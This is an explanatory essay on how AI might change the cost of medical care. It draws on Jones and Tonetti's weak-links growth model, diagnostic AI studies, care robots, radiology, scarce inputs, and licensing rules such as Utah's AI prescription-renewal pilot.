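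The elasticity is zero in the 100-unit example, where tasks cannot replace each other, and one in the formula under which heart surgery became free. The table below shows values in between. The second column applies Jones and Tonetti's production function to the 100-unit service, with wages unchanged. The other two columns use their formula for the gain in national output. When tasks that account for a share *s* of the economy become free and unlimited, output is multiplied by (1/(1−*s*))^(σ/(1−σ)), where σ is the elasticity.

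| Elasticity | Cost of the 100-unit service after AI | Gain in output from free software (2% of the economy) | Gain from free cognitive work (50%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 55 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 47 | 0.5% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 30 | 2% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 9 | 6% | 700% |
| 1 | 0 | unlimited | unlimited |

The cost of the service falls as the elasticity of substitution between judgment and hands-on work rises, because a clinic can then replace more of its expensive hands-on work with free AI judgment. For example, AI might question every patient at length so that fewer need an examination.

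Jones and Tonetti used an elasticity of 0.3 in their March 2026 draft. The later version uses 0.2, according to *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a reply to the paper by the blogger Bayesian Investor. To support a low value, Jones and Tonetti cite studies of how easily capital replaces labor. One review of that literature found a value of about 0.3, and two recent papers found values between 0.4 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these as upper limits because the studies also capture firms handing whole tasks over to machines.

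They also point to computers. Processing power has grown enormously since 2000, but the share of business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3 percent to 3.0 percent. If computing could easily replace other inputs, businesses would have bought so much more of it that its share would have risen.

None of this evidence is specific to medicine, where the elasticity could be higher or lower. It is probably higher over decades than over a few years, because providers have time to redesign a service around whatever has become cheap, as with knee replacement without a hospital stay.

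*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) uses the same reasoning to argue that unlimited free software would make Americans only about 2 percent richer, since software is about 2 percent of GDP. That figure matches an elasticity of 0.5 in the table. With the elasticity in the latest version of the model, the gain would be a quarter as large. *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) reports Jones's corresponding calculation that GDP would rise by 19 percent if AI replaced all cognitive work and that work made up half of the economy's inputs.

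These gains look small beside a halving of a service's cost because Jones and Tonetti hold everything else constant, so the people who used to do the automated work produce nothing new. If they all moved to the remaining tasks and did them as well as the people already there, the gain from free cognitive work would be about 138 percent instead of 19. Few accountants could become good nurses or electricians within a year, so the actual gain should lie between the two figures and rise over time. A clinic that replaces staff with software saves their wages immediately, but the country gets the full gain only when they find other useful work.

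### How fast the weak links might disappear

To forecast with the model, Jones and Tonetti needed to know how quickly machines have taken over tasks in the past. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list tasks that each industry has always needed and to estimate how much of each task machines did in different decades. By these estimates, machines did about a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. In a typical year, they took over around 2 percent of the tasks that people still did.

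Jones and Tonetti combined these estimates with official productivity data and concluded that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Most of the benefit of better machines came from using them for more tasks. If machines had been limited to the tasks they did in 1950, the economy would have lost at least 57 percent of its later productivity growth if the elasticity is 0.1, and at least 87 percent if it is 0.3, however good the machines became at those tasks.

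The results depend heavily on ChatGPT's estimates of how fast tasks moved to machines, an approach described in the paper as a "heroic measurement". If tasks moved half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the minimum gap between machines and people in private business would shrink from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

In the simulations, research produces ideas that improve machines faster than they improve people. Firms hand more tasks to machines, output rises, and some of the extra output pays for more research. In Jones's slides from May 2026, which have newer results than the March draft, income per person is 4 percent above its existing trend by 2040 and 15 percent above it by 2060 if automation follows its historical pattern. If all machines improve as fast as computers have, growth reaches 7.3 percent a year by 2030 and 13 percent by 2040, when income is 3.2 times its trend. That simulation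 starts in 2020 with growth of 4.7 percent, more than twice the long-run American rate, so the economy would already have to be far ahead of where it is for these figures to hold.

Rapid growth of this kind would not necessarily make hands-on services cheap. In Jones's main version of the fast scenario, labor keeps a roughly constant share of income, so wages rise about as much as income does. Suppose the 100-unit service still needed its 35 units of human work, and wages were 3.2 times what they would otherwise have been. That work would cost 112, bringing the cost of the whole service to 132, compared with 100 before AI. As in Baumol's model, the average worker could still afford it, because an hour's pay would buy well over twice as much of the service as before AI. But anyone whose income had not kept up would struggle to afford it.

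Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, argues that the model leaves out much of what is new about AI. He was responding to an earlier version, but the March draft keeps most of the features he criticizes. In the model, one stock of ideas improves machines at every task in a fixed pattern, whereas companies have a strong incentive to direct research at bottlenecks. If hands-on care becomes more than half the cost of a medical service, an invention that saves nursing hours becomes more valuable than another improvement in diagnosis. This is a good objection, but incentives do not guarantee results. Nursing has been expensive for a long time, so inventors have long had reason to reduce the hours it takes.

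Coey also suggests treating AI agents as digital workers, a third kind of input whose numbers can grow as fast as companies invest in them. Digital workers could relieve the shortage of human labor that slows growth in the model. In medicine, the benefit depends on which tasks they can do. Adding more of them would not lower the cost of the 100-unit service below 50, because judgment is already free and administration nearly free in that example.

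Coey also points out that people often use AI as a partner, whereas the model assumes that either a person or a machine does each task. This kind of partnership could help more with hands-on care. If an AI assistant let nurses and technicians do a quarter more hands-on work per hour, the 30 units of hands-on labor would shrink to 24. Coey adds that AI may speed up research, including research on better AI, in ways that estimates from the past 40 years cannot reflect. He says he has not built a model with these features, so it is unclear how much they would change the forecast.

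A larger disagreement is about robots. Bayesian Investor expects general-purpose robots to match a typical human worker around the end of this decade, whereas Jones and Tonetti's slower scenario implies the 2040s or later. With such robots, human labor would no longer be the weak link, and Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. In the unit-cost formula, *I* would equal one and *P* would equal *R/A*, so wages would drop out.

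In the 100-unit example, robots could take over the 30 units of hands-on labor and the last 5 of administration. They could also lower the cost of making drugs and constructing buildings, which accounts for part of the remaining 20. The costs left would be robots, energy, materials and land. Bayesian Investor expects limits such as energy to replace labor as the main constraint, and Conversable Economist points out that AI will not create more land or natural resources. Care could then become very cheap, but a hospital in the center of a large city would still occupy expensive land.

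The argument that robots will arrive soon rests mostly on progress in software. Bayesian Investor notes that AI can complete increasingly long computer tasks, and argues that this pattern will extend to physical work and that the remaining problems there are ordinary hardware engineering. Jones is more cautious because self-driving cars have taken more than 20 years to develop since a 2005 race for driverless vehicles. A robot that lifts frail patients must be at least as safe as a self-driving car and work in more varied places.

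Medicine and teaching could also remain exceptions in an economy full of robots. Jones and Tonetti think people will keep doing some tasks for at least several more decades, including helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night and running a kindergarten classroom. Bayesian Investor thinks machines will soon outperform people at whatever growth requires, but allows that something may prevent them from taking over dementia care, since the economy can grow without it. Dementia care could then become relatively more expensive, for the reason Baumol gave, even if the fast-growth forecast is right.

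Jones and Tonetti also consider a case in which people must always do 5 percent of tasks. If machines do the rest in unlimited amounts, output roughly doubles, assuming an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.2. Growth then slows to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks, which the paper assumes is half a percent a year.

### If displaced workers push wages down

So far, the wages of the remaining staff have risen or stayed the same. But AI could put so many people out of work that they compete for the jobs that are left and drive wages down. Bastani and colleagues find that whether wages rise or fall depends on the supply of capital, such as computers and robots. In their main model, investors supply as many machines as firms want at a constant rental cost. Automation then raises output and wages. If the supply of machines is fixed, firms have to spread them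 over more tasks, their rental cost goes up, and wages fall.

It is more realistic to assume a fixed stock of machines in the short run, when chips and data centers are scarce, and an elastic supply in the long run. If machines are scarce, a hospital will have to pay for AI, so some of what it saves on wages will go to the owners of computing capacity.

The next table shows the 100-unit service with free AI again, this time with different wages for the remaining staff. The last column shows how much work it takes to buy the service if everyone's hourly pay changes by the same percentage, with the work needed before AI set to 100.

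| Change in wages | Cost of the service | Work needed to buy it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up by half | 72.5 | 48 |
| None | 55 | 55 |
| Down by a quarter | 46 | 62 |
| Down by half | 37.5 | 75 |

Lower wages make the service cheaper in money but harder for a worker to afford. If wages fall by half, the service's cost drops by more than 60 percent, but the time a worker must work to pay for it falls by only a quarter. This is because the worker's pay has halved while equipment, buildings and drugs cost as much as before.

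AI can raise wages in some jobs and lower them in others. Jones contrasts radiologists with Uber drivers. Radiologists are more numerous and better paid than in 2016, when the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said medical schools should stop training them. They do more than read scans, and when software does most of a job, the remaining tasks can become more valuable. If software does the whole job, as in a self-driving taxi, the people who used to do it will earn less.

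The price of hands-on care depends on which jobs displaced workers can move into. A former office clerk can train as a home-care aide within weeks, so pay for aides could fall soon after large layoffs. Becoming a registered nurse takes years and a license, and becoming a surgeon takes more than a decade. Long-term care, which relies heavily on aides, could therefore become cheaper relative to surgery for a time. Retirees on fixed pensions would benefit, but aides would have less money for their own medical care.

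## Which medical tasks AI can do and which need people, equipment or supplies

An 82-year-old woman falls at home and breaks her hip. Someone has to read the X-ray, choose an operation, explain the risks to her and her daughter, get the insurer's approval, repair the joint, turn her in bed and help her walk again. The hospital also has to supply an operating room, a metal implant and a bed. AI can already do some of this work about as well as doctors, but it can do very little of the rest.

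| Kind of work | For the broken hip | What AI can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judgment | Reading the X-ray, choosing the operation, adjusting her drugs | Much of it, in tests on medical records |
| Communication | Asking how she fell, explaining the risks | Take a history and answer questions |
| Paperwork | Notes, billing codes, the insurer's approval | Draft most of it |
| Hands-on care | Operating, turning her in bed, helping her walk | Very little without a robot |
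| Physical inputs | Operating room, implant, bed, antibiotics | Help people use less of them |

Difficult decisions make up a small part even of the desk work. Ercole (2026), in *Healthcare AI for Automation or Allocation?*, used a language model to sort American health workers' tasks by the main kind of coordination each requires. Weighted by how often clinicians do them, 27 percent of their tasks were mainly about finding information and only 7 percent about reaching decisions. Monitoring and documentation accounted for 35 percent, and adjusting plans and coordinating with others for 31 percent. These figures don't account for how long tasks take or how much physical effort they involve.

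### Judgment

AI beats doctors by the widest margins on difficult written cases. Microsoft's MAI-DxO has one language model play five doctors, including one who proposes diagnoses, one who looks for flaws in them and one who watches the cost of tests. In results published in *Science* in October 2026, it solved about 83 percent of 304 puzzling cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (2026). Physicians who could look things up solved about 36 percent. In one case, the patient kept falling, bruised easily and had bleeding gums. OpenAI's GPT-5, working alone, pursued nerve disorders. MAI-DxO took into account the patient's stomach surgery and low fruit intake, and ordered the test that confirmed scurvy.

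Revell (2026) notes in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* that the physicians were generalists, who in practice would send many such patients to a specialist. The system also chose cheaper tests than the doctors did, but only in simulations, according to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026).

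Ordinary hospital records are messier than published cases. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston gave an OpenAI model the records of 76 emergency patients. When each patient had just arrived, the model named the right diagnosis, or something very close, in 67.1 percent of cases. Two experienced physicians did so in 50.0 and 55.3 percent, according to epocrates, a reference service for clinicians. M3 Global Research reports that the model was o1-preview, which OpenAI released in 2024. The researchers told NPR, in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026), that the model received only text, whereas a doctor also has to take in how a patient looks and sounds.

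In that study the AI received a ready-made record, but in *Diagnosing Before the Answer*, by Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), it had to decide what information to gather. The researchers built an exercise from 9,302 real emergency visits for chest pain. The AI starts with what the triage nurse knew, orders tests one at a time at a stated price, and stops when it is ready to give a diagnosis. Of ten models tested on 400 of the visits, the best was right about half the time. Every model missed between 24 and 45 percent of the time-critical conditions, such as heart attacks and blood clots in the lungs.

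All ten were fairly small models that anyone can download, and none was among the strongest available. Some of the newer ones were still more accurate than physicians on the same exercise, so being right half the time is better than it sounds. The exercise also shows that judgment affects how many physical resources a patient uses. The model with the highest diagnostic score ordered tests costing a median of $105 per patient, compared with $326 to $425 for the others. But it missed 30 percent of the time-critical conditions, and one of the models that ordered more expensive testing missed fewer.

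*Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, 2026) compared stronger models with physicians in 150 simulated primary care consultations in Polish. Each model or doctor had to question the patient before diagnosing. Eight physicians ranked the right diagnosis first in 57 percent of cases. The general-purpose models ranged from 67 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to 79 percent for Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Reviewers rated 26 percent of the physicians' treatment plans poor or very poor, compared with 5 percent of those from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

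These results deserve some caution because the patients were invented and the study comes from the maker of Doctorina, a medical AI product that scored 82 percent. Reviewers also graded the general-purpose models separately from the physicians. But the company had no obvious reason to favor its rivals' models, and all four beat the doctors.

There is less evidence on treating real patients. In *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026), reviewers judged that an AI agent's drug orders followed guidelines more often than the care hospital patients had received on their first day. Following guidelines is easier for software because it doesn't have to inject a drug or persuade a patient to take it.

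*A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with nine general cardiologists and the records of 107 patients who might have an inherited heart disease. For each patient, one cardiologist worked alone and another worked with AMIE, a medical AI from Google. Specialists who did not know which cardiologists had used AMIE found clinically significant errors in 24.3 percent of the unaided assessments and 13.1 percent of the aided ones. The cardiologists said AMIE saved them time in about half the cases and delayed them in about a fifth. In 6.5 percent of cases they noticed that AMIE had probably invented something clinically important, so a less attentive user might have done worse.

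Google has also tried AMIE on people who were about to see a doctor. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, asked 100 patients at a Boston clinic to describe their problem to AMIE by text up to five days before an urgent care appointment. Eight weeks after the appointment, the researchers checked the medical records of the 98 patients who had kept it. The final diagnosis was on AMIE's list of possible diagnoses for 90 percent of them and at the top for 56 percent. Reviewers who did not know which diagnoses and plans were AMIE's rated them about as highly as the clinic's, but found the clinicians' plans more practical and cost-effective.

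It is unclear whether the comparison favored AMIE or the clinicians. The clinicians could examine the patient, and most had AMIE's notes, which makes AMIE's near tie more impressive. But the study excluded emergencies, pregnancy and mental health problems, and it included only English speakers with a computer. It also had no comparison group, and Google's parent company paid for it (Live Well News, *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients*, 2026). *The Lancet* published the study in October 2026 (Schaekermann, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*, 2026).

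The Boston study also used more doctors' time than an ordinary visit, because a doctor watched every chat live, ready to interrupt, and the patient then saw a clinician. With this much supervision, the AI adds to the cost of a visit. None of the supervisors had to stop a chat for safety reasons, which suggests that a clinic could safely supervise less closely.

Giving doctors better advice has not reliably improved care. In one large trial in Kenya, patients did about equally well whether or not their clinicians had AI help. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a review of such tools, describes the evidence on diagnosis as mixed and includes a randomized trial in which 50 clinicians reasoned no better with OpenAI's GPT-4 than with their usual references. Those were older models, and doctors may learn to use advice better. But if the AI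 is often more accurate than the doctor it advises, most of the possible saving comes from letting it handle some cases alone. In a trial in Bangladesh, an autonomous program checked diabetic patients for eye damage before they reached the specialist, and the specialists' clinic completed about 40 percent more visits per hour.

### Conversation and paperwork

Patients in the Boston study were satisfied with their conversations with AMIE, and their attitudes toward AI improved afterward. Google has since added voice and video to the system. Palepu (2026), in *AMIE, our research medical AI system, demonstrates real-time clinical video consultation capabilities*, describes live video consultations, so far only in simulated settings. Taking a history is a large part of many visits, and patients can give theirs to an AI from home without taking up staff time. The clinician still has to read the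 result, and 27 percent of the clinicians who answered a survey in the Boston study said they had not had a chance to read it.

Programs that listen to a visit and write the doctor's note are already common, but the time savings are modest. Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles randomly assigned 238 doctors to use one of two such programs or neither. One program cut the time spent on notes by about 10 percent, and the other made no clear difference. Software should eventually do almost all of the note-writing, so the savings are probably small because doctors spend time checking and correcting the drafts.

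### Hands-on care

The United States has more than three million registered nurses and more than four million home health and personal care aides, who wash, dress, feed and lift people. The aides typically earn about $35,000 a year, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects their number to grow 17 percent between 2024 and 2034. Software can warn a nurse that a patient is getting worse, but the nurse still has to go to the patient and respond.

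Physical examination requires both judgment and hands-on work. In a British trial that covered about 200 general practices, some doctors received a stethoscope that uses AI to detect heart disease. Patients examined with it were about 2.3 times as likely to be diagnosed with heart failure as similar patients elsewhere, though this figure may overstate the device's effect because the doctors chose whom to examine. After a year, 70 percent of the practices given the stethoscope had stopped using it or rarely used it. The AI interpreted the sound in seconds, but a doctor still had to hold the device to the patient's chest and deal with the results, many of which were false alarms.

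Surgeons steer the surgical robots that hospitals commonly use. With the best known, Intuitive Surgical's da Vinci, the surgeon sits at a console a few feet from the patient and moves small instruments inside the body. The operation still needs an anesthetist and nurses as well as the surgeon. Nearly 10,000 of these machines were in use at the end of 2024, and surgeons performed about 2.7 million operations with them that year. A machine costs a hospital roughly $2 million, plus instruments and yearly maintenance. In 2010 the researchers Gabriel Barbash and Sherry Glied estimated that a robot added about $3,200, or 13 percent, to the cost of an operation, including the cost of the machine itself. Shorter hospital stays can offset some of that.

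Robots that perform surgery by themselves are at a much earlier stage. In July 2025, a team at Johns Hopkins University reported that a robot trained on videos of surgeons had completed a central part of gallbladder removal, clipping and cutting the duct and artery, in all eight attempts without a person steering it. It corrected its own mistakes but took longer than a surgeon. The gallbladders came from dead pigs. In living patients, a robot would also have to cope with bleeding, movement from breathing, and the rare patient with unusual anatomy.

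Japan has tried hardest to automate care for older people, and its government has subsidized robots since the 2010s. Yong Suk Lee, Toshiaki Iizuka and Karen Eggleston surveyed Japanese nursing homes about their robots, which were mainly bed sensors and devices for lifting residents. Their first study compared regions with larger and smaller subsidies, to separate the effect of the robots from other differences between homes that buy them and homes that don't. Homes that adopted robots employed more care workers and nurses, mostly on flexible contracts, and had less trouble keeping staff. Later work by the same team linked robots to fewer pressure sores and less use of restraints. The robots seem to have improved care without reducing the labor needed to provide it.

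The anthropologist James Wright spent months in a Japanese care home that was trying out three robots. He found that staff had to move, clean and supervise the machines. Within days they largely stopped using one that lifted residents, because wheeling it from room to room took too long.

Researchers at Waseda University in Tokyo are building a 150-kilogram robot called AIREC that can roll a person over in bed. In early 2025 they said it might be ready for care homes around 2030 and would cost at least $67,000. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 household robot, with remote human operators to help with chores it had not learned. The 1X robot is meant for laundry and dishes, not for lifting people.

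If a care robot cost $67,000, lasted five years and needed maintenance worth a tenth of its price each year, it would cost about $20,000 a year. It would pay for itself if it did a little more than half the work of one aide, and it could work nights. So safety probably does more than the price of the hardware to keep robots out of nursing homes.

### Radiology

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton advised against training more radiologists. He said it was "completely obvious" that AI would read images better than they did within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Ten years later, software can detect strokes, broken bones, lung nodules and many other findings, and radiology accounts for about three-quarters of the AI medical devices that American regulators have authorized.

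The best trial took place in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. Kristina Lång of Lund University and her colleagues randomly assigned more than 100,000 women either to this routine or to one in which AI scored the images first, two radiologists read the high-risk ones, and one radiologist read the rest. The AI routine required 44 percent fewer readings and found 29 percent more cancers. Results from January 2026 showed that the women screened with AI also had slightly fewer cancers diagnosed between screenings. Hinton was close to right about this task, since AI can safely take over a large part of the reading.

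American radiologists have nevertheless prospered. Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress* that in 2025 they earned an average of $520,000, about 48 percent more than in 2015, and training programs offered a record number of places. The Mayo Clinic, a hospital group that builds and uses many AI tools, employed 55 percent more radiologists in 2025 than in 2016. Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

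Some of the reasons are technical. Most of the authorized programs look for one or a few findings, while a radiologist has to notice anything that is wrong. Programs also tend to do worse at hospitals whose scanners or patients differ from those in their training data. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's center for AI in medical imaging, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection programs can slow radiologists down, because someone has to sort the true findings from the false ones. General-purpose models that draft a whole report could remove much of this difficulty.

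Radiologists' other duties also protect them. One study that Mousa cites found that reading scans took up only 36 percent of their time, with the rest going to tasks such as advising other doctors, teaching and performing procedures. But this protection is weakening because a smaller share of radiologists now perform image-guided procedures, such as needle biopsies, and those who work mainly at a screen are more exposed to better software. Half of American radiologists did no image-guided procedures in 2023, up from a third in 2008, according to Imaging Technology News' *Interventional Radiology Continues to be Increasingly Concentrated Among Fewer Radiologists* (2026).

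Other reasons are unrelated to the software's abilities. Rules usually require a physician to sign the report. What insurers pay for determines which imaging AI spreads, according to a market report from the data company MedScout, summarized in Imaging Technology News' *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook* (2026). The same report finds that hospitals, unable to hire enough radiologists, are buying AI to get through more scans with the ones they have. *Addressing Radiology's Workforce Crisis* (Siddiqui, 2026) also describes growing numbers of scans and too few people to read them. The Neiman Institute, a radiology research group, projected in 2025 that an aging and growing population would need 17 to 27 percent more scans by 2055. It expected the number of radiologists to grow by about as much, leaving the shortage roughly unchanged.

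Medical imaging also needs radiologic technologists, who position patients and run the scanners. In *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, a November commentary in *Fortune*, O'Donnell and Jones (2026) write that the San Francisco Bay Area has about 2,920 technologists, roughly 600 fewer than they would expect for a labor market of its size. Over the past year, employers there made about one hire for every four job postings, although typical pay is around $142,000 and the job does not require a bachelor's degree. O'Donnell and Jones both run training programs for health workers, so they have a reason to stress the shortage. Training can fix the shortage fairly quickly, since the program at the University of California, San Francisco takes 18 months and costs $15,000 per trainee, while a radiologist needs about a decade of medical school and hospital training.

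Better software for reading scans doesn't shorten a patient's wait for one of those technologists. It may lengthen the wait if doctors order more scans because the results come back faster.

### Inputs that AI does not produce

A lack of scanners, operating rooms or drugs can limit care just as a lack of technologists can. Haver Analytics' *AI, Baumol, and the Healthcare Hump* (2025) suggests that shortages of staff, beds and diagnostic equipment can outweigh the gains from new technology. It notes that productivity in British health care was still below its pre-pandemic level despite bigger budgets.

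When AI makes one part of a service cheap, the owner of a scarce part can charge more for it. Suppose a city has 100 scanner slots a day. A slot costs $200, including the technologist, and a radiologist charges another $100 to read the scan. At the full price of $300, 100 patients a day want a scan, and every $2 off the price would attract one more. AI then cuts the cost of a reading from $100 to $10. How much of that $90 saving reaches patients depends on how easily the city can add slots.

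| Supply of slots | Price of a slot | Price of a scan with reading | Scans a day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before AI | $200 | $300 | 100 |
| After AI, no new slots | $290 | $300 | 100 |
| After AI, each new slot costs $1 more than the last | $230 | $240 | 130 |
| After AI, unlimited new slots at $200 | $200 | $210 | 145 |

If the city cannot add slots, patients pay no less than before. More than 100 people a day would want a scan at any price below $300, so the scanners' owners can charge $290 for a slot and keep the whole $90 that AI saved. If slots are easy to add, patients receive the whole saving. Most cases fall in between, and slots usually become easier to add over time because hospitals can buy scanners and train technologists.

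When a government or insurer fixes the price, a shortage leads to longer waits instead of higher prices. This often happens with hospital beds. American hospitals had about 802,000 staffed beds in the decade before the pandemic and 674,000 after it, and the share in use rose from 64 to 75 percent, according to a 2025 study by Richard Leuchter and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles. The beds themselves were still there, but a bed counts as staffed only if there are workers, mainly nurses, to care for the patient in it, so the shortage of beds is partly a shortage of hands-on labor.

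Donor organs are a clear example of a fixed supply. Surgeons in the United States performed about 48,000 transplants in 2024, while more than 100,000 people were on the waiting list. The law forbids selling organs, so they are rationed by waiting list instead of by price. Even if AI detected kidney failure earlier and made every other part of a transplant free, surgeons could still perform only about 48,000 transplants a year, and the waiting list would probably be longer.

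A patented drug, by contrast, is scarce because only one company may sell it, even though making another pill often costs very little. If AI makes it cheap to diagnose a disease that only this drug treats, more patients will want the drug, and the company will have no need to lower its price and may be able to raise it. Patents last 20 years from filing, and companies spend many of those years testing the drug before they can sell it.

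Capacity for that testing is limited, because a trial needs volunteers who have the right disease, hospitals to look after them, and time for the drug to work. If AI proposes ten times as many promising drugs for one rare cancer, companies will compete for the same few thousand patients, and each patient will become more expensive to recruit. More computing power also won't let researchers find out today whether a drug prevents heart attacks over the next five years.

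### Whether AI will loosen these limits too

Optimists reply that all these inputs are scarce partly because people have not yet worked out how to make more of them or use fewer, and that AI can help with both. Magnetic resonance imaging already provides some evidence for this. A scan takes a long time because the machine has to collect a lot of data. In 2020, researchers at New York University and Facebook found that AI could build knee images from a quarter of the usual data, and that radiologists could use these images interchangeably with ordinary ones. Commercial scanners now include similar software. Halving the time per patient is nearly as good as adding a second machine, and it also lets each technologist do more scans.

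Hospitals can also treat more patients with the same number of beds. Knee surgery without an overnight stay needs no overnight bed, and software that predicts which patients can safely go home early would free more beds. Cheap monitoring lets some hospitals treat people at home, though a nurse usually still has to visit. Surgeons have transplanted kidneys from genetically modified pigs into a small number of patients, and American regulators allowed the first formal trials in 2025. If those kidneys last, the supply of kidneys will no longer be fixed. Gene editing made these transplants possible with little help from AI, but AI could speed up the next steps.

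In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. He argued that trials are slow largely because researchers have to detect small benefits from drugs that barely work. A drug with a large effect needs fewer patients and less time, and the first Covid-19 vaccines went from design to authorization in under a year. Amodei has a financial interest in AI, and the vaccines had unusual advantages, including emergency funding and a disease so common that trials with tens of thousands of volunteers produced results within months. But his statistical point is sound, because a trial needs only about a quarter as many patients to detect an effect twice as large.

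Early results from AI-designed drugs are promising but slow to arrive. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the target for its drug rentosertib and to help design the molecule. In a trial of 71 people with a fatal lung-scarring disease, published in 2025, patients on the highest dose gained about 98 milliliters of lung capacity over 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost about 20. The trial was too small to show whether the drug helps people live longer, and trials large enough to show that will take years.

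Regulators could shorten such waits by accepting an earlier sign that a drug works, such as a change in a blood test. They already do this for some cancers and for HIV. AI may find more of these signs, but to confirm that a sign predicts longer life, researchers still have to follow patients until some of them die.

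## Licensing, approval and liability

Doctronic, an American health company, offers a likely diagnosis from its website's AI for free and charges $39 for a video visit with one of its doctors. These prices come from the company's proposal attached to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The company also cited its own study of 500 urgent care cases, in which the AI's leading diagnosis matched the doctor's in 81 percent of cases and its treatment plan matched in 99 percent. If those figures are right, patients who pay the $39 are often buying advice they could have had for free, plus something only the doctor can legally add, such as a prescription.

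State laws reserve diagnosis, treatment and prescribing for licensed people, and each profession's *scope of practice* lists what its members may do. To get a medical license, a person must graduate from medical school, pass examinations and train under supervision, so software cannot qualify. A chatbot may explain what a rash could be, because publishing medical information is legal. But a pharmacist can fill a prescription only if a licensed prescriber has authorized it. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, an analysis by the law firm Dinsmore, treats both prescribing and the clinical judgment behind it as practicing medicine.

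A company that found a way around the licensing laws might still need approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates software as a medical device if it is meant to diagnose or treat disease. The company would also have to settle who compensates patients harmed by the software, because few hospitals want a product that could leave them with an unknown bill. These requirements are separate. Software authorized by the FDA would still need Utah's permission to practice medicine there, and that permission would not exempt it from federal device law.

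Software that writes bills and insurance claims faces far fewer obstacles than clinical AI. In *The barriers to realizing AI's promise in health care*, Owens (2026) quotes Caroline Pearson of the Peterson Health Technology Institute as saying that administrative uses of AI "are not regulated". The institute lists liability, oversight and scope of practice among the unresolved questions holding back clinical uses.

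### What a doctor's signature costs

Clinics usually satisfy the licensing laws by having a doctor approve each case. Suppose a doctor's time costs a clinic $200 an hour, an ordinary case takes the doctor 15 minutes, and the AI costs 50 cents a case.

| Who does the work | Doctor's minutes per case | Cost per case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doctor alone | 15 | $50.00 |
| AI, but the doctor repeats most of the work | 10 | $33.83 |
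| AI, and the doctor checks every case briefly | 3 | $10.50 |
| AI, and the doctor checks one case in ten | 0.3 | $1.50 |
| AI alone | 0 | $0.50 |

If a doctor checks each case for three minutes, the cost falls by 79 percent and the doctor can handle 20 cases an hour instead of four. Nearly all the remaining cost is the doctor's time. If the AI became ten times cheaper, the cost of a case would fall only from $10.50 to $10.05. Letting the doctor check only one case in ten would save far more than any further fall in the price of AI.

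For short tasks, a compulsory check can use up the whole saving. A doctor may need only two minutes to renew a routine prescription, and checking an AI's work properly could take as long. According to Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026), Doctronic charges Utah patients $4 per renewal, enough to pay for 72 seconds of a doctor's time at $200 an hour.

A quick check may also catch few errors. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues in Germany, radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. The most experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 82 percent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 46 percent of the time when it was wrong. Less experienced radiologists did much worse when the suggestion was wrong. Ercole warns that AI can shift work from treating patients to monitoring, auditing and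 managing liability, though this may still be worthwhile if it frees scarce doctors.

### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah is testing whether AI can safely renew prescriptions without a doctor checking each one. In October 2025, the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and its licensing division signed an agreement that lets Doctronic's AI renew prescriptions, at first with a doctor approving every renewal. The service opened in January 2026. The AI may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a drug or change a dose. Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, counted 192 eligible drugs in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The list excludes controlled drugs, such as opioids, and Doctronic left out injections.

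The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle. The software looks up the prescription in a national pharmacy database and asks the patient about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent laboratory tests. It then either sends a renewal to the pharmacy or passes the case to a doctor. The patient or the pharmacist can ask for a doctor at any point.

Under the original agreement, doctors had to approve the first 250 patients' renewals before they reached a pharmacy, review the next 1,000 patients' renewals after they did, and then check 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month. The state later tightened the first stage, and doctors must now approve 250 prescriptions in each group of drugs before that group can move to the second stage, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The state also removed two drugs from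 the program, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats but can itself cause dangerous ones.

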